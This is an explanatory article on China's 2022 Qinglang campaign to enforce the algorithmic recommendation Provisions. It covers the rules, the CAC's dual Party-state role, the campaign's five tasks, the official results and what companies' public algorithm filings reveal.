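# China's 2022 Qinglang campaign on algorithm governance

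## The rules behind the campaign and the body that ran it

From 8 April to early December 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, ran a campaign to make internet companies obey new rules on recommendation algorithms. It was officially called "Qinglang: 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms". Qinglang, which means "clear and bright", is the regulator's yearly series of internet clean-ups. The rules had been in force for less than six weeks when the campaign began. They were part of what *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) describes as the first detailed, binding regulation of common AI applications in any country, so the campaign is an early case of a state trying to enforce such rules.

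### What counts as a recommendation algorithm

A recommendation algorithm is software that chooses what a person sees and in what order, usually by predicting what will hold their attention based on past clicks, views and purchases. The standard Chinese example is the news app Toutiao, whose front page differs for every reader and becomes more tailored to them the longer they use it. The South China Morning Post reports that Douyin and TikTok, the video apps of Toutiao's parent company ByteDance, use the same algorithm.

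The legal text is broader. Its full name is the Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (from here on, the Provisions). Article 2, in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation from a Stanford University project, names five kinds of algorithm without explaining any of them. Everyday cases are easy to supply:

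- Generation and synthesis: an app that puts the user's face into a film scene.
- Personalised push: the stream of videos on Douyin.
- Ranking and selection: the "hot search" on the microblogging site Weibo, which is a trending list, a public ranking of popular topics or searches.
- Search and filtering: the results that a shopping app returns for "running shoes".
- Scheduling and decision-making: the system with which the delivery company Meituan hands an order to a particular rider and sets the time allowed.

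The rules count assigning a delivery rider's next order as a recommendation, though few people would call it one. Public complaints help explain why it was included.

### The complaints

The earliest complaint about recommendation algorithms came from the Communist Party itself. Sheehan, who traced the term "algorithmic recommendation" back through state media, finds that the trouble started with Toutiao, an app that let software choose the news and so threatened the Party's ability to set one narrative and decide which stories reached readers. The policy term for the problem is "information cocoon" (信息茧房), meaning a feed that has narrowed to what the user already likes. A Chinese legal commentary from early 2022, translated by the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that people inside such cocoons grow bigoted and that society loses its ability to agree on public questions, though it cites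 no measurements for this. It puts manipulated trending lists under the same heading, since a platform that buries some topics and promotes others can steer what everybody talks about.

Compulsive use was another grievance. In July 2021, the 148 million daily users of the news app Toutiao spent an average of 87 minutes a day on it, according to Analysys figures reported by the South China Morning Post. This average does not distinguish compulsive use from enjoyment. Fortune (2021) called encouraging addiction and excessive consumption fundamental to the design of these algorithms, because platforms sell users' attention to advertisers.

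Shoppers resented algorithmic price discrimination, which means charging users different prices for the same thing based on their data. The Chinese term is 大数据杀熟, roughly "using big data to fleece the regulars". The commentary cites a November 2020 survey in which 73 percent of respondents opposed the practice and 20 percent picked it as the problem that concerned them most, compared with 50 percent for misuse of personal data. The commentary gives no figure for how often platforms did it.

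In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation of Meituan and Ele.me, which together held almost 98 percent of the food delivery market. Their algorithms set delivery times so tight that riders ran red lights to avoid fines, and the suggested routes sometimes led against traffic or through walls. Sheehan and Du (2022) trace the response in *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations*. The investigation drew more than 3 million views on Weibo within a month. The day after publication Meituan gave riders eight minutes of "flexible time", and Ele.me offered customers a button for waiting five minutes longer, which critics saw as shifting the burden to customers. Police detained riders who tried to organise strikes. But in July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" for deliveries, and a month later the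 draft Provisions included an article on dispatch systems.

The campaign and the Provisions were part of a wider push against the big platforms between 2020 and 2022. In *The Great Rectification*, Creemers identifies six aims of that push, including content control and new social concerns. The Provisions serve both of these aims. An analyst told Fortune (2022) that they were half about consumer rights and half about tighter control of content.

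### From the draft to the final text

The CAC published its draft on 27 August 2021 and took comments until 26 September. Before the comment period closed, nine Party and state bodies, including the CAC and the Party's Central Propaganda Department, signed a guiding opinion on algorithms. A guiding opinion gives officials general direction, and this one, in DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021), sets out no fines. It set a goal of having a governance system in place within about three years, with clear responsibilities, working supervision and an "algorithm ecosystem" full of "positive energy", the Party's term for uplifting content in line with official values. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing’s War on ‘Negative Energy’* explains that the opposite term, "negative energy", is an official label for online expression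 that clashes with the state's picture of society.

The opinion already contained most of the 2022 campaign's tools: monitoring, technical assessment, punishment of violations, and filing (备案), which means submitting required information about an algorithm to the CAC. Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) called the plan a three-year campaign. The three years ended in autumn 2024, shortly before the CAC launched its follow-up action on algorithms.

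The final Provisions are dated 31 December 2021 and took effect on 1 March 2022. The CAC had issued the draft in its own name, but the industry ministry, the public security ministry and the market regulator also signed the final version. Compared with DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021), the final rules are stricter in some places and looser in others. The top fine rose from 30,000 to 100,000 yuan. New articles banned algorithmic fake news (Article 13) and monopolistic conduct (Article 15) and added care for older users (Article 19), and the article on workers now explicitly mentioned pay and rest.

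The final rules weakened some of the draft's protections for users. The draft had forbidden "discriminatory or biased user tags", the labels platforms attach to people to choose content for them. The final Article 10 bars only tags that use unlawful or harmful keywords. The draft had also given users a right to demand an explanation and a remedy when an algorithm greatly affected their interests, whereas the final Article 17 requires companies to explain themselves "according to the law". The final rules also dropped a fixed six-month period for keeping logs. The commentary that CSIS translated defends the change on tags on the ground that "discriminatory" was too elastic a word to apply. That may be right, but the final rules kept "mainstream value orientations", which is hardly more precise.

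### What companies had to do

The table below lists the main duties an inspector could check in 2022, with article numbers from the DigiChina translation. The last column shows whether the Provisions themselves set a fine for violating each duty.

| Subject | Duty | Article | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official values | Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread positive energy; show such content on front pages, trending lists and pop-up windows | 6, 11 | No |
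| Internal management | Set up systems for algorithm review, ethics review and data security; assign specialist staff | 7 | Yes |
| Compulsive use | Check algorithms regularly; build none that lead users into addiction or excessive spending | 8 | Yes |
| Trending lists | Do not manipulate lists or search rankings; do not fake accounts, likes or comments | 14 | Yes |
| Notice | Tell users clearly that an algorithm is at work; publish its basic principles, purpose and main workings | 16 | Yes |
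| Choice | Offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an off switch; let users choose or delete their tags | 17 | Yes |
| Minors | Push nothing that could harm them or lead them into internet addiction | 18 | No |
| Older people | Fit services to their needs; watch for fraud | 19 | No |
| Workers | Protect pay and rest in systems that assign work | 20 | No |
| Consumers | No unreasonable differences in price on the basis of habits or preferences | 21 | No |
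| Complaints | Provide a convenient channel, with time limits for replies | 22 | Yes |
| Filing | File the algorithm and display the filing number | 24, 26 | Yes |
| Security assessment | Assess services that can shape public opinion | 27 | No |
| Inspections | Keep network logs; give inspectors technical and data support | 28 | No |

Article 14 bars a company from manipulating its trending list to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires it to have a mechanism for manual intervention and to "vigorously" present content with mainstream values on that same list. A list ranked purely by what people searched for would satisfy Article 14 but might still breach Article 11. The two articles are consistent only if manipulation means interference for purposes that the state has not approved.

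Article 17 lets a company offer users either an off switch for algorithmic recommendations or a feed that ignores their personal characteristics. It therefore also requires less than press accounts of a right to "turn off the algorithm" suggest.

Under Article 31, officials first issue a warning or public criticism and order the company to correct the fault by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the circumstances are serious, they suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, at the time about 16,000 US dollars at most. The suspension would hurt a large platform far more than the fine. The English version repeats one article number in its list of duties that carry fines, but the official Chinese text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (2021), clarifies which articles apply.

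For each duty marked "no" in the table, Article 32 refers officials to other applicable laws. A platform that set riders impossible schedules or overcharged loyal customers therefore faced no fine under the Provisions themselves. The draft had assigned fines differently, attaching one to the article on mainstream values but not to the off switch. Other laws can cost a company far more, so the final arrangement was not lenient on content. In July 2022, during the campaign, the CAC fined the ride-hailing company DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars under the laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

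### Public opinion and social mobilization

Filing and security assessment apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or capacity for social mobilization, and the campaign gave large platforms of this kind priority for inspection. The Provisions don't define the phrase, but older CAC regulations do, as given in DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018). Article 2 of those regulations lists forums, blogs, microblogs, chat rooms, chat groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-apps. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or could incite people to "engage in specific activities". In plain terms, the test is whether people could use the service to form a shared view or to get one another to act.

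A commentary that the CAC published in March 2022, in CSIS's *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations*, justifies the extra duties by the risk to national security. The China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media policy, interprets the 2018 regulations as a sign that the government does not want new technology to catch it off guard. What the security assessment must cover supports that interpretation. A company has to examine how it verifies users' real identities, what records it keeps, how it would assist the police and state security, and how it guards against "losing control over social mobilization". The company may carry out the assessment itself, and officials then review the report on paper and visit if they think it necessary.

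The wording excludes few big platforms. Meituan and Ele.me both filed their dispatch algorithms, even though assigning delivery orders has no obvious connection to public opinion. Sheehan and Du attribute the filings to the Provisions' inclusion of dispatch.

### One office with two names

The CAC is both a state regulator and an office of the Communist Party. Jamie Horsley, a specialist in Chinese law, examines the consequences of this dual status in DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022). The CAC began in May 2011 as the State Internet Information Office, inside the Party-state's propaganda system. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, reorganised it and gave it charge of online content. In 2018 the State Council described it as "a single institution with two nameplates" and placed it among the bodies directly under the Party's Central Committee. As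 a Party body, it is the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. Its director at the time of the campaign, Zhuang Rongwen, was also a deputy head of the Central Propaganda Department.

The body that ran the campaign has a state name and a Party name, and translators write "Cyberspace Administration of China" for both. In Chinese, the Provisions, which are a state regulation, bear the state name, 国家互联网信息办公室. The order that launched the campaign bears the Party name, 中央网信办, and is addressed to the cyberspace offices of provincial Party committees, which were to enforce the Provisions (DigiChina, *Notice on Conducting the ‘Clear 2022 Comprehensive Governance of Algorithms’ Special Action*, 2022).

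This matters in practice because people can normally appeal against a Chinese government agency's decisions, sue it, and request information from it. The CAC's enforcement procedures allow appeals and lawsuits over punishments, but Horsley could find no case against the central office and doubts whether one is possible. At the local level, a court held in 2019 that the Harbin office was not an administrative organ that could be sued, but the Shanghai office was a defendant in 2020 and seems not to have contested its status. The CAC also does not publish its budget, its internal structure or the annual disclosure report required of agencies. Companies therefore had no sure way to contest an inspector's findings in 2022, and outsiders had no reliable way to request them.

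### What a "special action" is

A Qinglang "special action" (专项行动) is an enforcement drive in which the CAC and its local offices concentrate for a few weeks or months on applying existing rules to a particular target. CGTN (2022), the state broadcaster, dates the series to 2016. Fifteen actions took place in 2021, on subjects from celebrity fan culture to the running of user accounts. 21ST's *昨天,这个话题在热搜上“爆”了* (2022) gives the official totals for that year as more than 22 million items of content removed, 3,200 websites closed and 1.34 billion accounts "dealt with". The last number is close to the population of China, so it can hardly be a count of separate offenders. The series has continued, and the International Campaign for Tibet, an advocacy group, calls the drives "an institutionalized tool for annual cleanups".

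David Bandurski of the China Media Project regards these drives as a substitute for consistent and transparent rules. Officials get wide discretion over vague offences, companies delete too much out of fear, and another drive is soon needed because the last one settled little. In a separate piece for the project, he calls this "movement-style governance".

The algorithm action only partly fits that description. It was planned to last eight months, while most of the 2024 and 2025 actions on Bandurski's list lasted one to three. It also had a public rulebook with numbered articles, and an outsider could check compliance with several of them on a phone, such as those on the off switch and the filing number. The April 2022 notice made no new law, and its threats of punishment referred companies back to the Provisions.

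## What the official documents ordered and reported

### The March announcement

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) announced the campaign at a press conference on 17 March 2022, just over two weeks after the Provisions took effect. Sheng Ronghua, a deputy director of the CAC, presented the year's Qinglang programme of ten planned actions. The action on algorithms was seventh on the list, which also included actions on livestreaming, rumours, fake traffic and children's summer holidays. Topics from the press conference drew nearly 400 million views on Weibo within an hour, but most of the discussion was about a ban on disgraced celebrities returning to perform.

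Global Times' *Cyberspace watchdog to rectify improper use of algorithms* (2022) reports that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) had two targets for algorithms, information cocoons and algorithmic discrimination. The article explains algorithmic discrimination only as biased results in place of neutral ones. The term probably covers more than prices, because in January the CAC had listed algorithmic discrimination and algorithmic price discrimination as separate problems. *A further move in AI regulation* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the campaign would start soon, run to the end of the year and make companies carry out the Provisions.

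On 9 March, before the public heard about information cocoons, Sheng gave executives of the large platforms instructions with a different emphasis. The meeting was at Weibo, and executives from Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, Kuaishou, Meituan and Zhihu also had to attend. According to another law firm's briefing, Perkins Coie's *Enforcement Trends From China’s Cyberspace Regulator in 2022*, companies were to make sure that posts expressed loyalty to the Party and the country, give specific people responsibility for each task, and accept the leading role of the Party organisations in their offices. The meeting covered the whole Qinglang series, so none of these instructions was specific to algorithms.

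### The five tasks

The notice of 8 April consists of a paragraph of aims, five tasks and four instructions on how officials should behave. The tasks below are from DigiChina's translation.

1. Self-inspection. Companies go through all their uses of algorithms, compare them with the Provisions, assess their own "algorithm security capabilities" and fix what they find.
2. On-site inspection. The CAC leads a joint group, with other departments and local cyberspace offices, that visits "some" internet companies. Local offices may inspect others in their own area.
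3. Filing. Officials explain to companies what they must file and where to ask questions, then press them to submit the information.
4. Staff and rules. Companies set up a body and dedicated staff for algorithm security, in proportion to their size, and write internal rules. They also use their algorithms to spread positive energy and deal with illegal content, and they watch for abuse.
5. Correction by a deadline. Officials tell companies promptly about weak or missing measures and set a time limit for repairs. If a company has broken the law, they punish it under the Provisions.

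Campaigns like this were a familiar way to enforce laws in China. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025), a study of app privacy, counts four nationwide campaigns over four years and contrasts them with enforcement in Europe and the United States. The industry ministry ran those four campaigns with the CAC and two other agencies.

Apart from its own date, the CAC's notice gives only one, early December 2022, for the end of the campaign. It sets no target for the number of inspections, no length for the correction period and no requirement to publish results. It also does not define "algorithm security", although the phrase appears in three of the five tasks. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) examined the security self-assessment that companies upload with their filings and likewise could not tell how the regulator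 defined security. They thought it might mean control over public expression or might include technical matters such as attacks on a model.

The filing task suggests that compliance had begun slowly. The Provisions required a service to file within ten working days of its launch, according to Simmons & Simmons. By 8 April the rules had been in force for more than five weeks, yet officials still had to tell companies which of them must file and whom to consult. Presumably many had not filed, or did not know whether they had to.

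It is unclear how much inspectors could learn on a visit. Sheehan and Du mention a meeting at which ByteDance employees resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. If such meetings were typical, inspectors would have found it much easier to check a company's paperwork and its app's menus than to judge how its ranking system worked.

The CAC also ordered its inspectors to follow the epidemic rules, keep matters confidential, do no favours for relatives and friends, and avoid "covert manipulation".

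### An illustration: one platform, five tasks

This hypothetical example shows how the tasks fit together. Suppose a company based in Hangzhou runs a short-video app with 200 million users. In April its engineers list every system that selects or ranks content: the main feed, search, comments, the trending list and advertisements. Its lawyers check the list against the Provisions and find that the switch for turning off personalised videos is five menus deep and that users cannot delete their tags. The company moves the switch so that it is easier to find and adds a page where users can delete their tags.

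In May the company files its algorithms and appoints a head of algorithm security with a staff of twelve. The team writes rules on who may alter the feed, gives more weight to clips from state media, and tightens the filter for banned material.

The joint group visits the company in July. If it had not chosen this company, the provincial office in Zhejiang could have come instead. The inspectors read the self-assessment, try the app on a phone and ask for logs. They find that the company takes weeks to answer user complaints. They treat this as an unsatisfactory result, not a breach, and give the company thirty days to fix this. The company hires more people to answer complaints, then reports back.

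If the inspectors treated the company's slow replies as a weak measure, the matter would end there and need not become public. The company would face the penalties in the Provisions if they called the replies a violation instead. The notice has no test for telling a weak measure from a violation, so the inspectors would largely decide which it was.

### Consumer protection or control of information

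In its statement of aims, the CAC first tells officials to focus on users' concerns and safeguard their rights. Later in the same sentence, it tells them to urge companies to use algorithms to spread more positive energy and to handle "illegal and harmful information". Some observers have emphasized the first aim, and others the second.

Beijing Review, a state-run magazine, says the government's policies on algorithms since 2022 aim to protect users' rights and promote fairness. Simmons & Simmons lists disclosure and opt-outs first among the requirements and links them to worldwide interest in transparent AI. It adds that services able to shape opinion face the strictest oversight. Unnamed market watchers told Global Times that China shared most Western governments' concerns about market power and data. A Chinese article translated in CSIS's *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned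 Off* calls the new rules a world first but warns that they would be hard to put into practice.

Sheehan and Du put more weight on control. They think China's regulation of algorithms has mostly been about how recommendations spread information, and that the registry reinforces the Party's position as the final judge of what counts as a risk. They don't treat the social aims as a pretence, and point to the articles on monopoly and on delivery drivers' working conditions.

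The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has never presented the two aims as conflicting. When it introduced the Provisions in January 2022, it listed ideological security, social fairness and the rights of internet users, in that order, as being at risk from the misuse of algorithms.

The wording of the April notice gives some support to the view that the campaign was about control. The notice mentions users' rights as a general purpose, while both its aims and its fourth task require companies to use their algorithms to promote positive energy and deal with illegal content. It doesn't mention information cocoons or algorithmic discrimination, the two targets from the March press conference, or the off switch for recommendations, minors, older people or delivery riders. The campaign covered these only because the notice refers to the Provisions as a whole.

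The CAC repeated the duty to spread positive energy, for which the Provisions set no fine, so it may not have left out other articles simply because officials already had the Provisions. The priority given to platforms with influence over public opinion is weaker evidence, because nearly every large platform meets that legal test.

### One signature, no company names

Four government bodies issued the Provisions, but only the CAC's Secretariat signed the notice. The notice mentions other departments only once, without naming them, as partners in the joint inspection group. This may have mattered for complaints outside the CAC's usual work, such as those about pricing, which falls more naturally to the market regulator. The notice gave that regulator no task of its own. All four bodies jointly issued the notice for the 2024 campaign, and TechNode's *Chinese authorities issue notice to regulate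 online platform algorithms* (2024) lists price discrimination, delivery workers and the manipulation of trending topics among its targets.

The 2022 notice does not mention trending lists, although the Provisions cover them in some detail. Inspectors could still have examined the lists under the Provisions, but the notice did not specifically require it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) may have left trending lists to its other actions that year. At the March press conference, it said that the action on livestreaming and short video would regulate ranking lists on those services, and a separate action dealt with fake traffic. The CAC addressed trending lists more directly in 2023, when Liu (2023), in the newspaper *Legal Daily*, reported a Qinglang action on short-video platforms and trending lists, describing them as places where traffic gathers.

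The CAC did not name any companies either. The names most often attached to the campaign come from a Bloomberg report, which Caixin Global reprinted as *China Targets Big Tech’s Algorithms in Persistent Crackdown* (2022). The report described a drive to rein in internet giants "from ByteDance Ltd. to Tencent Holdings Ltd." but made clear that the regulator had not identified any. South China Morning Post's *China targets algorithms from the likes of Tencent, ByteDance as crackdown persists* uses the same wording, so the two articles are one source. *Chinese Cyberspace Administration launches Qinglang 2022 Comprehensive Algorithm Governance audit*, an entry in the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, goes further and gives ByteDance and Tencent as examples of companies that the CAC would inspect. Both were obvious candidates, but the notice does not confirm that either would be inspected.

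### The official totals

On 28 March 2023 Niu Yibing, another deputy director of the CAC, announced the results of the 2022 Qinglang series. Qingdao Zaobao's *2023年“清朗”专项行动重点整治九大方面问题* (2023) attributes the figures to 13 actions, three more than the CAC had planned in March 2022. The CAC had already published separate totals for all its law enforcement. South China Morning Post's *China’s cyberspace watchdog reports ‘significant results’ in online platform regulation* (2022) gives the totals for the first half of 2022, and Global Times' *China's cyberspace authorities continue standardizing online law enforcement* (2023) gives those for the full year.

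| What the total covers | Period | Reported results |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 Qinglang actions | 2022 | Over 54.3 million items of content removed; 6.8 million accounts dealt with; 2,890 apps and mini-programs taken down; 260,000 groups and forums closed; 7,300 websites closed |
| All CAC enforcement | January to June 2022 | Over 3,400 platforms summoned; 283 fined; 177 apps removed |
| All CAC enforcement | 2022 | 8,608 websites and platforms investigated; 6,767 warned; 512 fined; 621 told to suspend functions or updates; 420 apps removed |

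Global Times uses the word "investigated," but the official Chinese term is 约谈, which means calling a company in for a talk. About 6 percent of the websites and platforms counted as 约谈 received fines.

Neither the Qinglang figures nor the enforcement figures list the algorithm campaign separately, and its results can't be calculated from them. The two sets overlap to an unknown degree. The Qinglang series took down 2,890 apps, far more than the 420 in the enforcement total for the whole year, partly because the Qinglang figure includes mini-programs. The enforcement figure is higher for websites, with the CAC and the telecoms authorities cancelling the licence or registration of 25,233 illegal sites, more than three times the number that the Qinglang series closed.

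The Qinglang figures are also a poor measure of algorithm governance. Deleted posts and closed accounts are typical results of a drive against rumours or pornography. A campaign on algorithms would produce inspections, filings, new staff and altered settings, and Niu's totals include none of these. The totals also vary with the choice of target. The number of accounts dealt with fell from 1.34 billion in 2021 to 6.8 million in 2022, while the number of websites closed more than doubled. These changes are not good evidence that the CAC had become either much gentler or much harsher.

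The cases reported alongside the totals give little information about algorithm enforcement. Global Times includes algorithm abuse among the CAC's targets for 2022, but its examples are about content. Taobao paid a fine because shops on its marketplace had spread prohibited information, and Weibo and WeChat paid fines over problems that the newspaper does not connect with algorithms. The South China Morning Post's summary of the half-year report mentions livestreaming, short video, online abuse, fake traffic and ghostwriters. It has no separate entry for algorithms, although the campaign was nearly three months old by the end of June.

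### Penalties, and a missing report

On 21 July 2022, in the campaign's fourth month, the Cyberspace Administration of China fined DiDi 8.026 billion yuan, and fined its chairman and its president one million yuan each. The case grew out of a cybersecurity review and rested on laws other than the Provisions, which allow a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan for a company. The penalty is easy to mistake for a result of the campaign because of its timing and because DiDi relies on algorithms to match drivers with passengers.

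No report on the algorithm campaign's own results has been found, nor has any count of companies inspected or faults detected, any penalty that officials attributed to the campaign, or any provincial account of local visits. Digital Policy Alert records the launch on 8 April 2022 and no later event, and still gives the status as "under deliberation". A provincial office may have published an account that has not been found, and the CAC may hold full records that it never released.

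Chinese regulators published such details in other cases. In the same month as the DiDi decision, the Hainan office of the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the operators of two dating apps 200,000 yuan each and reported the number of offending accounts and posts, along with the articles of law. After inspections during the 2024 campaign, the Shanghai authorities also gave details about algorithms. MLex's *12 platforms, websites in Shanghai urged to fix algorithm flaws following inspections* (2025) lists incomplete management of user tags and a failure to disclose how trending lists work.

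The official silence in 2022 could mean that inspectors found little, that companies corrected their faults before any penalty was due, or that officials followed the instruction on confidentiality. The CAC may also have wanted to avoid publicity. Investors were already nervous, and on the day it issued the notice, the CAC also reported talks with a dozen technology companies about job cuts, according to the South China Morning Post. The published record is not enough to rule out any of these explanations.

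The notice remains good evidence of what the CAC wanted and how it planned to proceed, because it was an instruction to the officials who had to carry it out. Evidence of whether any feed, price or delivery time changed as a result would have to come from the companies' filings and the platforms themselves.

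## What the public algorithm filings reveal

Filing is the only one of the five tasks in the April notice that left a public record broken down by company. The record shows which large platforms described their algorithms to the state, but it contains very little about how those algorithms work.

### How a company files

Under Article 24 of the Provisions, providers of services with public opinion properties or capacity for social mobilization must file their details through the CAC's online algorithm registry within ten working days of launch. They submit their name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text they propose to make public. They must report any later change within ten working days, and cancel the filing within twenty working days if they close the service.

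The national or provincial cyberspace office then has thirty working days to answer. Under Article 25, in DigiChina's translation, officials can refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete. They need not decide whether the algorithm is fair or safe. If the materials are complete, they issue a number and publish the filing. The company must display the number in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information. A company that files false materials can lose its number and, in serious cases, pay the same fine as for other breaches.

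Companies write the public portion of their algorithm filings. The Guangzhou city government's guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* lists four documents for an algorithm filing: a letter of commitment, a statement of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm security, the security self-assessment, and the content for publication. Visitors to the registry see only the last document.

The filing number also contains some information. Its first six digits appear to be the official code of the district where the company has its registered office. The seventh digit from the end matches the type of algorithm, following the order of the five types in Article 2, and the next two digits seem to be the year. Meituan's number for its dispatch system ends in 5220011, which would mean type five and the year 2022. Article 23 requires officials to grade services by influence, number of users and importance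 of data, but the published list has no column for a grade.

### The first list

The CAC published its first list on 12 August 2022, four months into the campaign. The law firm Linklaters counted 30 algorithms from 24 companies, used in 37 apps, 11 websites and 4 mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one such as WeChat). Six of the companies belonged to Alibaba (Taobao, Tmall, DingTalk, Cainiao, Youku and the delivery arm of Ele.me), so the list covers fewer than twenty corporate groups. Of the 30 algorithms, 17 are for personalised push, four for search, four for ranking, three for scheduling and two for generation.

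The list itself, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), gives each algorithm one row and usually one sentence on its purpose. ByteDance's row covers a single algorithm used in Douyin, Toutiao and Xigua Video. It lists the algorithm's signals: past clicks, viewing time, likes, comments, shares and "dislikes". It does not give their relative importance, so a reader can't tell whether the feed favours what people watch longest or what they say they like. The complaints about compulsive use are largely about that difference.

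Meituan's row is even shorter, describing an algorithm that calculates an order's expected delivery time and matches the order with a rider. *Renwu* investigated this kind of system in 2020, but the row doesn't cover how Meituan sets the time or whether it has loosened the deadlines since then. Ele.me's delivery arm describes its system more warmly, as one that gives orders to riders who have time to spare and are going the same way.

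Tencent News and Baidu were more candid in two other rows. Tencent News wrote that it selects quality news and orders it using an "intervention strategy" (干预策略). It did not explain whether editors or fixed rules intervene, but its row is the only one of the four on ranking that doesn't mention user data. Baidu filed a censorship filter, which finds and deals with illegal content in users' posts, under the legal category of search and filtering.

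### Why job sites and a stock app filed

Alongside news and other content services, the list includes algorithms that recommend jobs and consumer goods, arrange food deliveries and turn speech into text. Linklaters had expected mostly content services, since the filing duty covers only services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. It suggested that companies may have been eager to show that they complied, or that provincial offices may have been telling them that the duty was broad. The firm singled out Futu, whose stock information app was the only financial product on the list, and found it unclear whether Futu had to file or did so out of prudence.

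According to Futu's entry, its algorithm recommends articles based on what users browse, click, follow and share. The app therefore spreads articles among people who can follow one another's interests, much as a news app does. Cainiao's entry is harder to explain, because its algorithm predicts when a parcel will arrive.

The Guangzhou guide gives some support to the explanation about officials. It states that anyone using recommendation algorithms to provide online information services in China must file, and it mentions the public opinion test only in a marginal note quoting Article 24. On that reading, all 30 entries belong on the list. However, the guide comes from one city, and it must date from after 2022 because it also covers the large AI models that later came under separate rules. Companies had reason to file as a precaution in any case, since filing took some paperwork and failing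 to file could bring a fine or a suspension during a campaign.

### The formula for Weibo's "hot search"

Behind each row, the registry has a page with a little more detail. Sheehan and Du found that these pages usually consist of six short answers, under headings such as "Algorithm Fundamentals". Their example is Weibo's trending list. Weibo's description amounts to this formula:

score = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

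Sheehan and Du say that an observer who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed it. An example with invented numbers shows how little it specifies. Topic A, a singer's divorce, has 600 points for search, 700 for discussion and 500 for dissemination, with a coefficient of 1.2. Topic B, a factory fire, has 1,500, 300 and 200 points, with a coefficient of 1.0.

| Invented case | Topic A | Topic B | Top of the list |
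|---|---|---|---|
| The formula as published | 1,800 × 1.2 = 2,160 | 2,000 × 1.0 = 2,000 | A |
| Searches count double | 2,400 × 1.2 = 2,880 | 3,500 × 1.0 = 3,500 | B |
| Scores halve every six hours, and A's activity is six hours old | 1,080 | 2,000 | B |
| An editor puts Topic C, with a score of 300, in first place | 2,160 | 2,000 | C |

Weibo's description would sound equally accurate in all four cases. It gives no weights and no rule for how quickly old activity stops counting. It also doesn't define the factors it lists. "Search popularity" could mean the number of searches or the number of different people searching, measured over ten minutes or a day, with or without suspected fake accounts.

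Under the Provisions, the most important omission from Weibo's filing is manual intervention, which Article 11 requires. If the formula alone determined the list, Weibo was in breach. If other factors also shaped the list, the filing leaves them out, and a reader can't tell whether they were the intervention that Article 11 requires or the manipulation that Article 14 bans.

### What the regulator received

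When the list came out, observers disagreed about how much the companies had disclosed. In the BBC's *Chinese internet giants hand algorithm data to government*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that the information looked "surface level" and that the algorithms themselves did not seem to have been submitted. Zhai Wei, a competition law specialist at a university in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that the companies' submissions were "much more detailed than what was published for sure", since some of the material involved business secrets.

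Schaefer and Zhai were partly talking about different things, since Schaefer was judging the published entries and Zhai the private file behind them. Schaefer was more tentative about the private file, calling the regulator's access to code "a big question mark" in an interview for McGregor's *China's Big Tech built some of the world's most powerful algorithms* (2022). Bloomberg's report, which Caixin Global carried as *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), also left open how much software the companies had revealed in private.

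Four months later, Sheehan and Du found better evidence in the user manual that companies download from the registry's website. Its screenshots show some of the forms that the public never sees. On one form, companies name every dataset used to train the model, both open-source and self-built, and give the source of the data. They also state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. On another form, they upload the security self-assessment as a PDF. The manual mentions further sections on "Algorithm Strategy" and on risks and their prevention, but does not show them.

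Zhai was right that the regulator received more than it published. But Sheehan and Du saw no sign that companies had to hand over code or give officials direct access to their systems, as some reports had assumed. A blank form also can't show how carefully, or at what length, companies completed their self-assessments.

Sheehan and Du compare the registry with model cards, short documents in which AI developers describe what a model is for and how well it performs, often for different groups of people. A model card can help outsiders look for bias. The registry emphasizes security, and its public version contains less information than the government's. A shopping app's public filing contains nothing that someone could use to test whether the app charges loyal customers more.

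Even a rough picture of the main algorithms could help officials decide what to demand next, since before the registry existed they did not know what information they lacked. Schaefer also saw a use for the registration numbers, which let the CAC direct enforcement at a particular algorithm instead of a whole company.

### Registration or licence

A later dispute concerns how much power filing gives the state. Filing may be only registration, where companies notify the regulator and carry on, or it may work as a licence, which would let the regulator keep a product off the market.

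*The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) reports lawyers' observations that many AI firms only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and needed no licence before launch. Sheehan came close to the opposite conclusion in the same year, writing that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security. Both passages describe generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, after China issued rules for it in July 2023, not the algorithms for feeds and trending lists that companies filed in 2022.

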